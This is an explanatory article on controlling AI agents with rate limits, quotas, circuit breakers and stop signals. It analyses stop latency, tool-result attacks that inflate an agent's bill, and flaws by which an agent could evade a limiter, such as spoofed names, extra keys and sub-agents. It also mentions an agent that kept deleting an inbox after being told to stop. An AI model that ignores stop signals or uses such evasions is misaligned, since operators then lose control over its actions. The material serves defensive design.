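# Rate limits, priority classes and stop signals for AI agents

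## What rate limits, priority classes and stop signals are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and ordinary software does it, such as sending an email, editing a file or making a payment. An action is anything an agent does that affects a system outside itself. Agents act quickly and often with nobody watching, so the people who run them put controls on the software that carries out their actions. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time. A priority class determines whose requests go first when more arrive than the system can handle. A stop signal tells an agent to pause or quit, or takes away its permission to act. Network engineers worked out much of the theory behind these controls between the 1970s and the 1990s, for terminals and data packets, and a good deal of it also applies to agents.

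### The agent loop and where to limit it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the loop behind its coding agent, Claude Code, in five steps. The software gives the model a prompt and descriptions of the tools it may use. The model replies with text, requests for tool calls, or both. The software runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model. The model's replies and the tool runs alternate until a reply contains no tool call. The software then returns the final answer. A request to fix some failing tests might take four turns, with one to run the tests, one to read two files, one to edit one of those files and rerun the tests, and one to report success.

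OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs on the same cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. A cap on turns means different things for the two companies, because Anthropic counts each pass round the loop as a turn, while OpenAI counts everything from the user's message to the agent's answer as one turn.

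A builder can put limits in four places: the model provider, the agent's own software, a gateway between the agent and the outside world, and the service the agent acts on.

The provider's limits are already in place. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps on requests and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per minute, and on monthly spending. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that all four publish similar limits. These limits are coarse. Anthropic applies them to a whole organisation, or to a workspace within it, so one agent stuck in a loop can use up the allowance it shares with the others. They also count calls to the model rather than the actions that result, and a single reply can request a shell command that sends ten thousand emails.

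In the agent's software, the builder can cap the number of turns and the money spent. Anthropic points out that a cap of two turns would have halted the test-fixing agent before it edited anything. An agent can exceed its spending cap because Claude Code can count a reply's cost only after the reply arrives. The overshoot can be the price of one reply plus whatever the agent's sub-agents (helpers that the main agent has started) spend before they stop. The builder can also attach hooks, pieces of code that run before a tool call and can block it. Blocking a call does not end the agent's loop. The model receives the refusal as if it were a tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

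A gateway is software that the agents' actions must pass through. Because it can count actions and tell agents apart, it is the natural place for most of the controls, provided the agents can't bypass it. Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for its agent governance toolkit, shows a typical arrangement with one limit for each agent and another for all agents combined. An action goes ahead only if it is within both limits.

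A mail server, bank or database that receives an agent's requests can also set its own limits, which apply even if the agent bypasses the gateway. But the operator of such a service often sees only a customer's account and cannot tell which agent made a request.

### Kinds of limit

| Term | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps actions, or use of a resource, per unit of time | An agent may send 30 emails a minute |
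| Quota | Caps the total over a long period or a whole task | An agent may spend $50 on a task |
| Cap on simultaneous work | Caps how much may be unfinished at one moment | An agent may keep five browser sessions open |
| Priority class | Decides which waiting requests go first | A customer in a live chat goes ahead of an overnight report |
| Circuit breaker | Halts activity automatically after repeated failures | After five failed payments in a row, the gateway refuses payments for a minute |

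These controls fail in different ways, and a builder usually needs several. A rate limit of two new jobs a second still allows 7,200 jobs to run at once if each lasts an hour. Only a cap on simultaneous work prevents that. Anthropic uses both for its batch service, which handles work that can wait. It limits requests per minute and caps the processing queue at 200,000 to 500,000 requests, depending on the customer's tier.

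An agent also needs to respond differently to rate limits and quotas. Anthropic's servers return the same error code, 429, whether an organisation has sent too many requests this minute or has reached its tier's spending cap for the month. Most rate-limit errors include the number of seconds to wait. Spending-cap errors never do, and every retry fails until the next month begins or somebody raises the cap, so an agent whose software treats both errors alike could keep retrying for weeks.

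A priority class changes the order of a queue without adding capacity, so it has no effect when there is no queue. Model providers already sell priority classes. Ansari lists priority and "flex" processing among OpenAI's service options. Unlike rate limits, which respond to volume, circuit breakers respond to problems, and Microsoft extends the term to breakers that trip when an agent behaves anomalously.

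### The token bucket

Anthropic and Microsoft both enforce their rate limits with a mechanism called a token bucket. The bucket holds at most b permits and refills at r permits a second until it is full. Each action uses one permit, and the limiter refuses actions when the bucket is empty. The "tokens" in the name are these permits, not the tokens that a language model reads and writes. In any T seconds, an agent can use the permits that were in the bucket at the start, which number at most b, plus those added since, which number at most rT, so it can take at most b + rT actions. *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997), an Internet standards document, applies the same bound to bytes of network traffic. With r = 2 and b = 20, an agent can take at most 40 actions in any ten seconds and 7,220 in any hour. Most of the total comes from b over a few seconds,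 but nearly all of it comes from r over hours. A token bucket is therefore a poor substitute for a quota, because the same agent may take more than 172,000 actions in a day without exceeding its limit.

### Kinds of stop signal

Pausing stops the loop but keeps its history and unfinished work, so that somebody can resume it. Cancelling abandons the current task and leaves the agent ready for another. Terminating ends the program. Withdrawing permission leaves the program running, but the gateway or the service rejects its further requests.

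Existing products combine these controls in different ways. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, reports cancellation from outside separately from running out of turns or tokens, so an operator can tell afterwards whether somebody stopped the agent or it hit a cap. Microsoft's kill switch terminates the agent and rolls back the steps of any multi-step job it had partly finished. Ansari describes how Anthropic throttles, then suspends, then terminates the access of customers who break its usage policy. Terminating access withdraws permission to call the model, but the customer's program may still be running.

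Pausing, cancelling or terminating an agent requires reaching the machine it runs on. Withdrawing its permission works at the gateway, whatever state the agent is in. A lease is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it, so not renewing it is enough to stop the agent.

An agent that has stopped showing output may still be working. Telnet, an early system for using a distant computer over a network, had one command to interrupt a process and another, Abort Output, that let the process finish but hid its output. A stop button that closes the chat window but leaves the agent's loop running also only hides the output.

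Stop signals can also be in-band, travelling along the same path as the agent's ordinary traffic, or out-of-band, travelling along a separate one. Typing "stop" into the conversation is in-band. The message waits until the software next calls the model, and the model may then carry on anyway, as an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw did when it kept deleting its owner's inbox. Out-of-band signals include calling a cancel function from another program and revoking the agent's credentials at the gateway over an administrator's connection.

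Telnet's designers recognized early that in-band signals can be delayed along with the data around them. A person at a local terminal could press a BREAK key to regain control of a "runaway" process. *Telnet Protocol Specification* (Postel and Reynolds, 1983) explains that over a network, flow control (the mechanism that holds data back when a receiver cannot keep up) might leave that signal in a buffer along the way. Its solution follows *A Note on Protocol Synch Sequences* (McKenzie, 1973), which combines an out-of-band signal to get the receiver's attention with an in-band marker to show how much of the data to process in response. In the 1983 version, the attention signal is an urgent notice that flow control does not delay. When it arrives, the receiving program scans the waiting data, discards the ordinary text, acts on any commands such as Interrupt Process, and returns to normal at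 the marker.

That notice was exempt from flow control but shared a network connection with all other traffic, so a broken connection would have blocked the notice too. A builder who wants a stop signal to bypass the limits and still arrive if the main connection fails has to provide for each separately.

### Fifty agents and one gateway

Suppose that 50 agents share a gateway that carries out one action at a time. Each action takes 10 milliseconds, so the gateway can handle 100 a second. Each agent has its own token bucket, which refills at r = 2 tokens per second and holds up to b = 20. The gateway checks the agent's bucket before adding an action to the queue, and carries out queued actions in order of arrival. The buckets limit the 50 agents to a combined average of 100 actions a second, which equals the gateway's capacity.

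Bursts, meaning many requests in a short time, can create a backlog of actions that the gateway has accepted but not yet carried out, even when no agent exceeds its limit. If all 50 buckets are full and every agent uses all its permits at once, 1,000 actions arrive together and the gateway needs ten seconds to work through them. If the agents then keep acting at 2 a second each, the backlog doesn't shrink, because new work arrives as fast as the gateway clears the old. Wroclawski warned that a network queue left by a burst may likewise never clear if the flow receives only its promised rate, so the network must have some way to lend the flow extra bandwidth. Fifty unrelated agents would rarely burst together, but fifty copies of one agent easily could if they were all waiting for the same service to come back after an outage.

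Now suppose one of the agents goes wrong, and an operator sends a stop signal through the gateway like any other request. The signal joins the queue behind 1,000 actions. The stop latency, the time from when the signal is sent to when the last action takes effect, is about ten seconds at best. During that time the gateway keeps carrying out queued actions, which may include the faulty agent's.

Without the buckets, a single agent could cause a longer delay. If it runs a script that sends 500 actions a second and the gateway clears 100, the backlog grows by 400 a second. An operator who notices after ten seconds finds 4,000 actions waiting, and the stop signal waits 40 seconds behind them. With its bucket, the agent could have queued only 20 actions at once, which the gateway clears in a fifth of a second. Limits on each agent therefore protect against one runaway agent, but they protect much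 less when many agents fail together or when one agent can start others that each receive a new bucket.

The central problem in designing a stop path is that a runaway agent can create the congestion that delays the order to stop it. An exempt channel, whose messages do not count against the ordinary limits, can bypass that congestion, but it can also be abused. Anyone who can forge a stop signal can halt all 50 agents, and anyone who can pass off ordinary requests as urgent can get them handled first. A faulty monitor that issues 1,000 stop signals by mistake would, at 10 milliseconds each, occupy the gateway for ten seconds, as long as the burst did. A builder can instead reserve capacity for stop signals, say 5 of the gateway's 100 actions a second, which no other traffic may use. If stop signals may use only that share, a flood of them cannot block other traffic, but a genuine signal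 may have to wait behind false ones, and a single forged signal still gets through.

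## Choosing what to count and how high to set the limit

The 50 agents in the example have r = 2 and b = 20 only because those numbers are easy to work with. Anyone building a real system has to decide what one permit covers and how many permits an agent gets. The unit matters at least as much as the number, because an agent can stay within a limit on the wrong unit and still do a lot of damage.

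### What each unit misses

| Unit | What a limit on it controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Load on a server | The cost and effect of each request |
| Model tokens | Use of the model | What the agent does with the model's output |
| Tool calls | Length and speed of the agent's loop | The difference between reading a file and deleting it |
| Writes | Changes and clutter in other systems | The size of each change, and leaks of data the agent has read |
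| Irreversible actions | Permanent damage | Damage from many small, reversible actions |
| Money | Waste, however slow | Harm that costs nothing, such as deleting a database |

A slow loop can stay far below any sensible limit on requests. Suppose an agent submits a job that costs $1.50, gives up waiting for the answer, and submits the same job again every 30 seconds. Its limit is 120 requests a minute, and it makes two. Over a 60-hour weekend it makes 7,200 requests and spends $10,800. A limit on tokens per minute would probably miss the loop too, because its token use is spread over the whole weekend. SD Times' *The $1.6 Million Weekend* argues that gateways miss such loops because they check each request in isolation, and recommends keeping a running total for each session and looking for repeats. The article names no company, date or document to support the $1.6 million figure, which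 is an illustration at best.

A spending cap would end the loop at whatever sum the builder chose, but only if every cost is counted. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers Agentic Workflows, in which agents sort bug reports, write documentation or propose fixes. GitHub's *Cost Management* splits the cost of a run into machine time and model use, so a cap on model spending leaves machine time uncapped. Budgets can also stop applying when the billing changes. According to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026), individual users' budgets don't apply to model use that GitHub bills directly to an organisation. GitHub's cost figures are estimates, and it advises customers to check them against the provider's bill.

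Tool calls and writes are closer to the harm, but their effects vary greatly in size. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a way to secure agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. One tool in the proposal sets how many copies of a service run. Changing the number is routine, but setting it to zero takes the service down, and a limit on writes would count each change as one write.

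Counting only irreversible actions avoids some of this trouble, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. Reversible actions can also add up. A project's maintainer can delete one pointless comment in seconds, but deleting 5,000 would take days.

### Weighting actions by risk

A gateway can require more permits for riskier actions. If a draft needs one permit, an email to a customer ten and a refund twenty, a full bucket of 20 is enough for 20 drafts, two emails or one refund. The agent can never collect enough permits for an action that needs more than b, which is a simple way to mark actions that always need a person's approval.

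If the weights are proportional to the worst harm each action could do, the bucket limits total harm for any mix of actions. If one permit stands for c of harm, the agent can do at most c × (b + rT) of harm in T seconds. For example, if c is $5, an email can do up to $50 of harm and a refund up to $100, and the agent can do at most $450 of harm in 35 seconds. The dollar values will be guesses, but counting an email and a refund equally is also a guess about their relative harm.

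The right weight often depends on an action's arguments and on where it happens. Podala Narasimha's gateway checks the arguments and blocks requests to set a service to zero copies. The proposal lets agents read data and suggest changes on any system without approval. Agents may make changes freely on development systems, must notify somebody when they change staging systems (where teams rehearse releases), and need approval to change production. Deletions need approval on development and staging systems, and the system blocks them in production.

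*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) likewise ties each level of autonomy to its own permitted tools, checks and execution budget. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change configurations. That supports generous limits on reading and tight limits on writing, except where an agent can both read confidential data and send it out.

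A flurry of minor actions can leave too few permits in a shared bucket for an important one. Separate caps for each type of action avoid this and are easier to explain, but their worst case is worse because an agent may use up every cap.

### Deriving the limit from tolerable harm

If T is the time it takes to stop an agent, the token bucket's bound of b + rT actions also limits the damage:

actions before the stop ≤ b + r × (time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver)

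Detection starts with the first harmful action and ends when a person or a monitor notices. Deciding includes any investigation and sign-off. Delivery is the stop latency. If the three stages take 35 seconds in total, each agent in the example can take 20 + 2 × 35 = 90 actions. If they take 2.5 hours, each can take 20 + 2 × 9,000 = 18,020. If all 50 agents fail together, they can take 4,500 and 901,000 actions respectively. The later discussion of whether stop signals should bypass the limits gives the sources for both times.

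A builder can also calculate the limit from the harm the operator can tolerate. If one action can do at most h of harm and the operator can tolerate H in total, b + rT must not exceed H/h, so r can be at most (H/h − b)/T. Suppose the operator can tolerate 100 wrong emails from an agent whose bucket holds 20. The agent may send about 2.3 emails a second if the response takes 35 seconds, but only 32 an hour if it takes 2.5 hours. If the operator can tolerate only ten wrong emails, a bucket of 20 is too large whatever the refill rate. If even one is unacceptable, no rate is low enough, and a person has to approve each email before it goes out.

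The response time should reflect a bad case rather than an average one, because a fault that begins on a Friday night may run until Monday. H should also be divided among agents that could fail for the same reason. If H is 100 emails and 50 copies of one agent share it, each copy gets two.

The formula assumes that every action passes through the limiter, that the agent cannot obtain extra buckets, and that the gateway discards queued actions when the stop arrives. It also treats harm as a simple sum, although the hundredth wrong email may do less harm than the first, and deleting the last backup does far more harm than deleting the one before it.

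A quota limits harm regardless of how quickly anyone reacts. An agent with a quota of 200 emails per task can send at most 200, whether someone stops it after a minute or a week, provided it cannot start new tasks with fresh quotas. For harmful but infrequent actions, a quota is usually better than a rate limit.

A limit should be low enough to keep harm tolerable and high enough to allow ordinary work. For existing workflows, GitHub suggests using the cost of the most expensive recent run as a conservative cap, and the command it gives fetches the last five runs. Five runs are too few, because if costs vary at random and the work stays the same, the next run has a one-in-six chance of costing more than all five and being cut off. Using the last 99 runs would reduce that chance to one in a hundred. If normal work needs more than the harm formula allows, the builder should speed up detection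 or make the actions easier to undo before considering a higher limit.

### Limits in current products and proposals

Model providers set request and token limits by customer tier, not by how much damage a customer's agents could do. Anthropic's cap on queued batch requests, for example, would be far too high as a limit on emails or payments.

GitHub sets much lower limits on what agents may write. An agent in Agentic Workflows can only read. It records the changes it wants, and after it exits, a separate program checks them and makes those the workflow permits. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that a rogue agent could otherwise overwhelm a project's maintainers with pointless issues (reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes). By default, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* allows one new issue, one pull request, one comment and one merge per run. An agent may also add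 labels five times, close ten pull requests and post ten comments on lines of code. Security alerts from code scanning have no cap. Customers can change many of these numbers, which seem to be sensible judgements about nuisance and risk rather than calculated values.

The caps matter most where agents can start other agents. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* warns that one workflow could start three agents, each of which starts three more. At that rate, the fifth generation would have 243 agents, whereas a cap of one would keep each generation to a single agent. That page gives a default cap of one for starting other workflows, but the newer list in *Safe Outputs* gives three. If those workflows can start others, a cap of three allows the growth that the older page warns about.

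GitHub also caps spending on models. Its draft *AI Credits Specification* (2026) sets defaults of $10 per run and $50 per workflow in any 24 hours. The daily cap does not apply when a person starts the run, because GitHub does not want to block deliberate use. It also does not apply when another workflow calls the capped one, because GitHub expects the calling workflow to monitor its own budget. A builder who relies on the daily cap therefore has to check that every calling workflow has one.

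For larger customers, GitHub's *Managing AI credits* recommends a budget for the whole enterprise and a limit for each user. GitHub's *Cost centers now support AI credit pools* (2026) describes a cap that keeps one department from using credits that another department's licences paid for.

For agents on Kubernetes, Podala Narasimha proposes budgets for tool calls, changes per period, tokens and money, but gives no numbers and reports no measurements. The proposal is more specific about circuit breakers, which should trip after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals by the policy system, or when a change does not improve the reading that prompted it. For example, an agent might keep restarting a service whose real problem is a faulty database. Each restart succeeds, so a breaker that counted only errors would never trip, but one that checked for improvement would.

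The right number of failures depends on how often actions fail for harmless reasons. If one action in ten fails this way, and failures are independent, the chance that three given actions in a row all fail is 1 in 1,000, and for five it is 1 in 100,000. An agent that takes 2 actions a second all day would trip a three-failure breaker about 155 times and a five-failure breaker once or twice. Real failures tend to cluster, so false trips would be more common than this.

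### Experiments on running up an agent's bill

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested specific thresholds against attacks that waste an agent's money. The attacks work because the software typically resends the whole history, including earlier tool results, each time it calls the model, and the provider charges for all of it. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls use N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T input tokens. With P = 500 and T = 1,000, going from ten calls to thirty increases the input ninefold, from 50,000 tokens to 450,000. An attacker who controls one of the agent's tools can therefore raise the bill by returning long, plausible results that invite another call.

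The team built six versions of this attack. The simplest returned padding and asked for another call. Others varied the padding's format, spread the calls over several tools, started small and grew, asked the model for long answers, or adjusted their size to stay under a suspected limit. The main experiment covered 243 attack and ordinary sessions on six model families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all older than today's strongest models.

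In the worst session, total input reached 14,293 times the size of the first prompt. That ratio makes the attack look more expensive than it was, because sessions began with a message of only 2 to 10 tokens. Even ordinary sessions on GPT-4o had a median ratio of about 36. The dollar amounts are more informative. Of the 69 attack sessions the team had prices for, 51 cost more than $0.10 and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025. Clawdrain, a study cited by Zhang and colleagues, measured a six- to sevenfold increase in token use in a more realistic test on OpenClaw.

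The team then tried four kinds of limit, each with three presets:

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Prompt tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth of the prompt between turns, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Tool turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
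| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth limit also trips when the prompt grows by more than 2,000 tokens and by more than a set multiple of its original size (2, 3 or 10, depending on the preset).

All three presets stopped all 41 recorded attacks when the team replayed them. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the team also built sequences designed to stay below particular thresholds, and the moderate preset stopped those too. In 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23 and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two. The growth limit usually tripped first, and at the moderate setting it interrupted only 2 of 1,050 ordinary test runs. Spending can exceed the spending cap, as it can with Claude Code's cap. One constructed sequence that drew long answers from the model cost $0.105 before the $0.10 cap stopped it.

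The moderate limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 of the longer legitimate test tasks, which took 8 to 12 steps. After the team made that limit depend on how the stored history was growing, it interrupted none of them, but the $0.10 spending cap still stopped seven.

In another test, on 24 tasks, the team compared a fixed $0.10 cap with a budget that rose as the agent made progress. The software running the agent checked for ten milestones and raised the budget to $0.13 after seven and $0.16 after all ten. The agent completed 22 tasks with the rising budget and 13 with the fixed cap, at average costs of $0.113 and $0.099 respectively.

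This test does not show that checking progress caused the improvement, because the team did not try a fixed cap of $0.16. The advantage of the rising budget is that an agent stuck in a loop would still stop at about $0.10. The test also used one small model and tasks whose correct answers the team knew in advance, and few real jobs have milestones that software can check so exactly. The order of the runs also seems to have mattered. The agent with the fixed cap completed 4 of 12 tasks when it ran first and 9 of 12 when it ran second, after the provider had cached some of the input. The safest lesson is that builders should test a cap on the longest legitimate tasks, because almost any cap will look harmless on short ones.

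### What to do when an agent reaches a limit

Delaying an action suits bursts, since the work still gets done. GitHub makes an agent wait 10 seconds after assigning a task to another agent before it can assign the next, and 5 seconds between workflow starts. Customers cannot turn these delays off. But a delay doesn't stop a slow loop, and an action that waits too long may no longer be appropriate when it runs. For example, a payment reminder may go out after the customer has paid.

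Refusing an action is suitable when a quota is used up or the action is forbidden. The refusal is returned to the model, which may then try another way to do the same thing, so the message should state whether waiting would help, and the gateway should count repeated refusals towards a circuit breaker. GitHub can also refuse whole runs, for instance after a user has started five in an hour. By default, that limit exempts anyone with permission to change the project, so it mainly affects outsiders.

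Stopping the agent makes sense when it reaches a spending cap or a circuit breaker trips, because further work would probably make things worse. GitHub stops an agent after 20 minutes by default. Stopping can leave a job half done, but holding back the agent's writes until it exits, as GitHub does, should reduce that risk.

Some products only send an alert or bill the excess when usage exceeds a limit. *API Cost Protection*, from the gateway vendor Zuplo, relays a report in The Register about a three-developer startup whose key for Google's Gemini models was stolen. The thief ran up an $82,314 bill in 48 hours, while the startup normally spent $180 a month. An alert might have reached the developers in time, but a hard cap would not have depended on them reading a message.

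Asking a person for approval suits actions that are potentially harmful, hard to undo and infrequent. It is the only response that can allow a good action while blocking a bad one of the same kind, but it takes someone's attention.

### How many approvals a person can review

A reviewer who needs two minutes to understand each request, and does nothing else, can handle 30 requests an hour. The 50 agents in the example can take 360,000 actions an hour, so the reviewer could handle only one action in 12,000.

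Even that is too many, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. In the standard queueing model, with random arrivals and varying review times, the average time from request to decision is the average review time divided by the fraction of time the reviewer is free. At 24 requests an hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and a decision takes ten minutes on average. At 28.5 an hour, it takes 40 minutes. Podala Narasimha proposes that each approval cover one exact action and expire after a while, so that nobody can reuse it for something else. If requests also expire while they wait, agents in a long queue will have to ask again, which makes the queue longer.

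A reviewer under pressure may also start approving requests without reading them. Podala Narasimha calls this approval fatigue and tries to limit it by letting agents propose changes as pull requests, which people review later. This removes the interruptions, but people still have to read the pull requests. GitHub's cap of one pull request per run helps, but 50 workflows that run every hour could still open 1,200 a day. The number of runs therefore needs a limit too, and a sensible starting point is the number of pull requests people can read in a day.

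Another option is to review plans instead of actions. In *SPOQ*, Carbowitz and Kumar (2026) had a person check the plan for a software project before agents carried it out. In a benchmark of their own system, defects fell from 0.47 to 0.03 per task. One approval can cover many actions, but it offers little protection unless the gateway blocks actions outside the plan.

Neither work measured how many approvals a person can review well in an hour, and the number surely depends on the kind of request. A builder can measure it by mixing a few requests that deserve refusal in with the real ones and tracking what share of them the reviewer catches as the load increases. The limit on approvals should be below the load at which that share starts to fall.

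## Keeping agents from exceeding their limits

A limit works only if the gateway counts correctly. An agent can exceed a well-chosen limit if its count resets at the wrong moment, if it appears under several names, or if each copy of the gateway keeps a separate count. Refused agents also cause trouble because they usually try again, often all at once.

### Counting actions over time

The simplest limiter uses a fixed window. It counts the actions in each clock minute and starts again from zero when the next minute begins. If the limit is 120 a minute, an agent can take 120 actions in the last second of one minute and 120 more in the first second of the next, for a total of 240 in two seconds, without exceeding the limit in either minute.

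With a sliding window, the gateway instead counts actions over the past 60 seconds. It stores a timestamp for every action it allows, and refuses a new one if it has already allowed 120 in that period. This count is exact, but the gateway may have to store 120 timestamps for each agent. To use less storage, it can keep only the totals for the current and previous clock minutes and assume that the previous minute's actions were evenly spaced. Suppose an agent took all 120 actions in the last second of the previous minute. Thirty seconds later, the gateway estimates that only 60 of them fall within the past 60 seconds, although all 120 do. It therefore allows 60 more, and the agent can take 180 actions in about 31 seconds.

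The table compares these methods with token buckets that have the same average rate.

| Method | Most actions in 2 seconds | Most actions in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 120 a minute | 240 | 240 |
| Exact sliding window, 120 a minute | 120 | 120 |
| Token bucket, r = 2 and b = 20 | 24 | 140 |
| Token bucket, r = 2 and b = 120 | 124 | 240 |

Over a minute, a token bucket with a large b is no better than a fixed window. The sliding window allows the fewest actions in that time, but an agent can take all 120 at once. If fifty agents did so, the gateway in the earlier example would need a minute to work through the 6,000 actions. A small bucket protects the gateway better, and a builder who also needs an exact total can require each action to pass both the bucket and sliding window checks.

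Parts of the same product may enforce rate limits differently. Microsoft's Python limiters use token buckets, while its *agentmesh-mcp 3.2.1*, a package for the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect agents to tools), uses a sliding window. Setting both to "120 a minute" would not give agents the same limit.

Running several copies of a gateway creates another counting error. If three copies each keep their own buckets, an agent that spreads its requests among them can take 6 actions a second instead of 2, with bursts of 60 instead of 20. Sharing one count fixes this only if each copy checks for a permit and takes it in a single step. Otherwise, two copies can both allow an action on the last permit. Microsoft uses locks to prevent this among the threads of one program, but those locks don't work across machines.

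### Limits for the whole fleet

Each of the 50 agents in the example can stay within its limit while together they send the gateway 1,000 actions at once. If the whole fleet also shares a second bucket that refills at 90 permits a second and holds 100, the gateway accepts only 100 of the 1,000 actions and refuses the rest. A stop signal that joins the queue then waits about one second instead of ten. The backlog also shrinks afterwards, because the gateway clears 100 actions a second and accepts at most 90.

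Microsoft checks the agent's own bucket before the gateway takes a permit from the shared one. In the reverse order, one agent sending 500 requests a second could empty the shared bucket, even though its own limit would refuse nearly all of them. Microsoft's example settings allow each agent 10 requests a second with bursts of 20, and all agents together 100 a second with bursts of 200. Ten busy agents can therefore use up the shared allowance, so a shared limit needs a rule for dividing capacity when it runs short.

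An agent can get around its individual limit by starting sub-agents. If it starts nine, and all ten agents have buckets with r = 2 and b = 20, the group can take 20 actions a second, with bursts of 200. Microsoft puts each sub-agent one privilege level below its parent, which lowers the sub-agent's limit but does not cap the number of sub-agents. Under the toolkit's default limits, a standard agent can take 20 actions a second alone, but it and ten sub-agents at the lowest level can take 70 together. Adding a bucket for the whole task, between the agent's bucket and the fleet's, fixes this. Every action then needs a permit from all three buckets, so starting more sub-agents does not raise the task's total limit.

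If a gateway counts requests by access key, an agent with three keys gets three separate allowances, so the gateway should count by the task or owner behind the keys. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers one way to do this. According to its *Add rate limits to a gateway*, customers can limit traffic by caller, tool or destination, and can block a caller by setting its rate to zero. They can group traffic by up to ten attributes but cannot change the attributes after creating the limit, so they need to decide beforehand what counts as one caller. Kamino (2026), in *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*, dates the feature to 6 August 2026.

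### Privilege levels in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft documents its limiter in enough detail to show where such designs can go wrong. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents the toolkit as open-source security software for agents. Microsoft's draft specification, *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), sorts agents into four privilege levels, called rings, mostly by a trust score between 0 and 1.

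| Ring | What it allows | Trust required | Actions per second | Burst | Tools at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, root | Changes to the control system | Closed to agents without a human engineer's approval | 100 | 200 | 32 |
| 1, privileged | Irreversible actions | Above 0.95, plus consensus | 50 | 100 | 16 |
| 2, standard | Reversible actions | Above 0.60 | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| 3, sandbox | Reading | None | 5 | 10 | 2 |

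The limits rise with the damage an agent can do. In a 35-second response, a sandboxed agent could read 185 things, while a privileged one could take 1,850 irreversible actions. To limit harm, the limits should fall as potential damage rises, although the current order makes sense for protecting a server from untrusted callers. However, the limiter lets a builder require more than one permit for an action. If each irreversible action required 50 permits, a privileged agent could take one a second, and no more than two at once.

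One limit can also make another redundant. In Microsoft's combined example, web requests first pass through a limiter that allows each agent 10 a second, so standard and privileged agents never reach their higher limits of 20 and 50. Only the sandbox limit makes any difference.

If an agent's ring is missing from the table of rate limits, Microsoft gives the agent the standard limits, which are four times the sandbox's. Microsoft is more cautious about missing rings when it decides which resources an agent may use, and applies the sandbox's restrictions. A builder should also apply the sandbox's rate limits when a ring is missing.

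### Full buckets, false names and forgotten agents

When an agent changes rings, Microsoft's limiter replaces its bucket with a new, full one. An agent that has just spent all 40 of its permits gets ten more when a fall in its trust score demotes it to the sandbox, and another 40 if it returns to its former ring. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor* uses the same score, 0.60, for demotion and promotion, so an agent whose score hovers there could change rings repeatedly. If it changed every second, it could average 37.5 actions a second, nearly twice the standard rate.

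The fix is to carry over the old bucket's balance, up to the new bucket's capacity. An agent with no permits left would then start in its new ring with none. This would comply with Microsoft's specification, which requires a new bucket after a change of ring but does not require a full one. Separate thresholds, such as promotion at 0.65 and demotion at 0.60, would also make ring changes less frequent.

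A more serious weakness is how the limiter identifies agents. In Microsoft's web example, it takes the agent's name from a request header, a labelled line that the caller writes. An agent that invents a new name for each request gets a full bucket every time, so only the fleet-wide limit restrains it. It could then take 100 actions a second instead of 10 and leave none for other agents. It could also send requests under another agent's name and use up that agent's permits. Requests with no name share a bucket labelled "anonymous", so an agent could double its rate by omitting its name from half its requests.

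The toolkit's internal limiter takes a session name as well as an agent name, and appears to keep a separate bucket for each pair. The tutorial reads the session from a header too. An agent could therefore get a new bucket by changing only the session name.

To close these gaps, the gateway should identify callers by something they cannot make up. AWS can base limits on a signed token or on the identity its cloud platform assigned to the caller. A builder using Microsoft's example could verify the agent's credentials, then replace any name the agent supplied with the verified one. The gateway should refuse requests without a verified name and count all of an agent's sessions together. Verifying the name also matters when it determines the agent's priority.

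The third weakness is limited memory. Microsoft's limiter keeps at most 100,000 buckets by default and deletes the oldest to make room for another. If the deleted bucket was empty, its owner gets a full one on its next request. An attacker sending 1,000 invented names a second would need 100 seconds to fill the table, and would gain only 20 actions when its own bucket was deleted. The attacker would gain far more by using the invented names directly, so identity should be fixed first.

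A small table is much riskier. The tutorial demonstrates deletion with a table that holds only ten buckets. If eleven agents took turns, each one's bucket would be deleted before its next turn, and the limit on individual agents would have no effect. The table still needs a cap, because unlimited names could exhaust the gateway's memory. The gateway can safely delete only full buckets, because their replacements would also start full. A bucket that holds 20 permits and refills at 10 a second is always full after two idle seconds. If no bucket is full, the gateway should refuse new names until one is.

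Microsoft's separate detector for unusual behaviour has a counting problem too. It divides an agent's call rate by a normal rate, multiplies the result when the agent calls functions above its own ring, and trips a circuit breaker at a score of 10. One example in the tutorial sets the normal rate at 10 calls a second but stores at most 1,000 calls from the past 60 seconds, so the highest rate its formula can produce is 16.7 calls a second. Even when a sandboxed agent calls root functions, which triples its score, the score reaches only 5 and the breaker never trips. To detect ten times the normal rate over a minute, the detector would have to store 6,000 calls. In the combined example, it also misses calls that the limiter has refused, which are among the best evidence that an agent is out of control.

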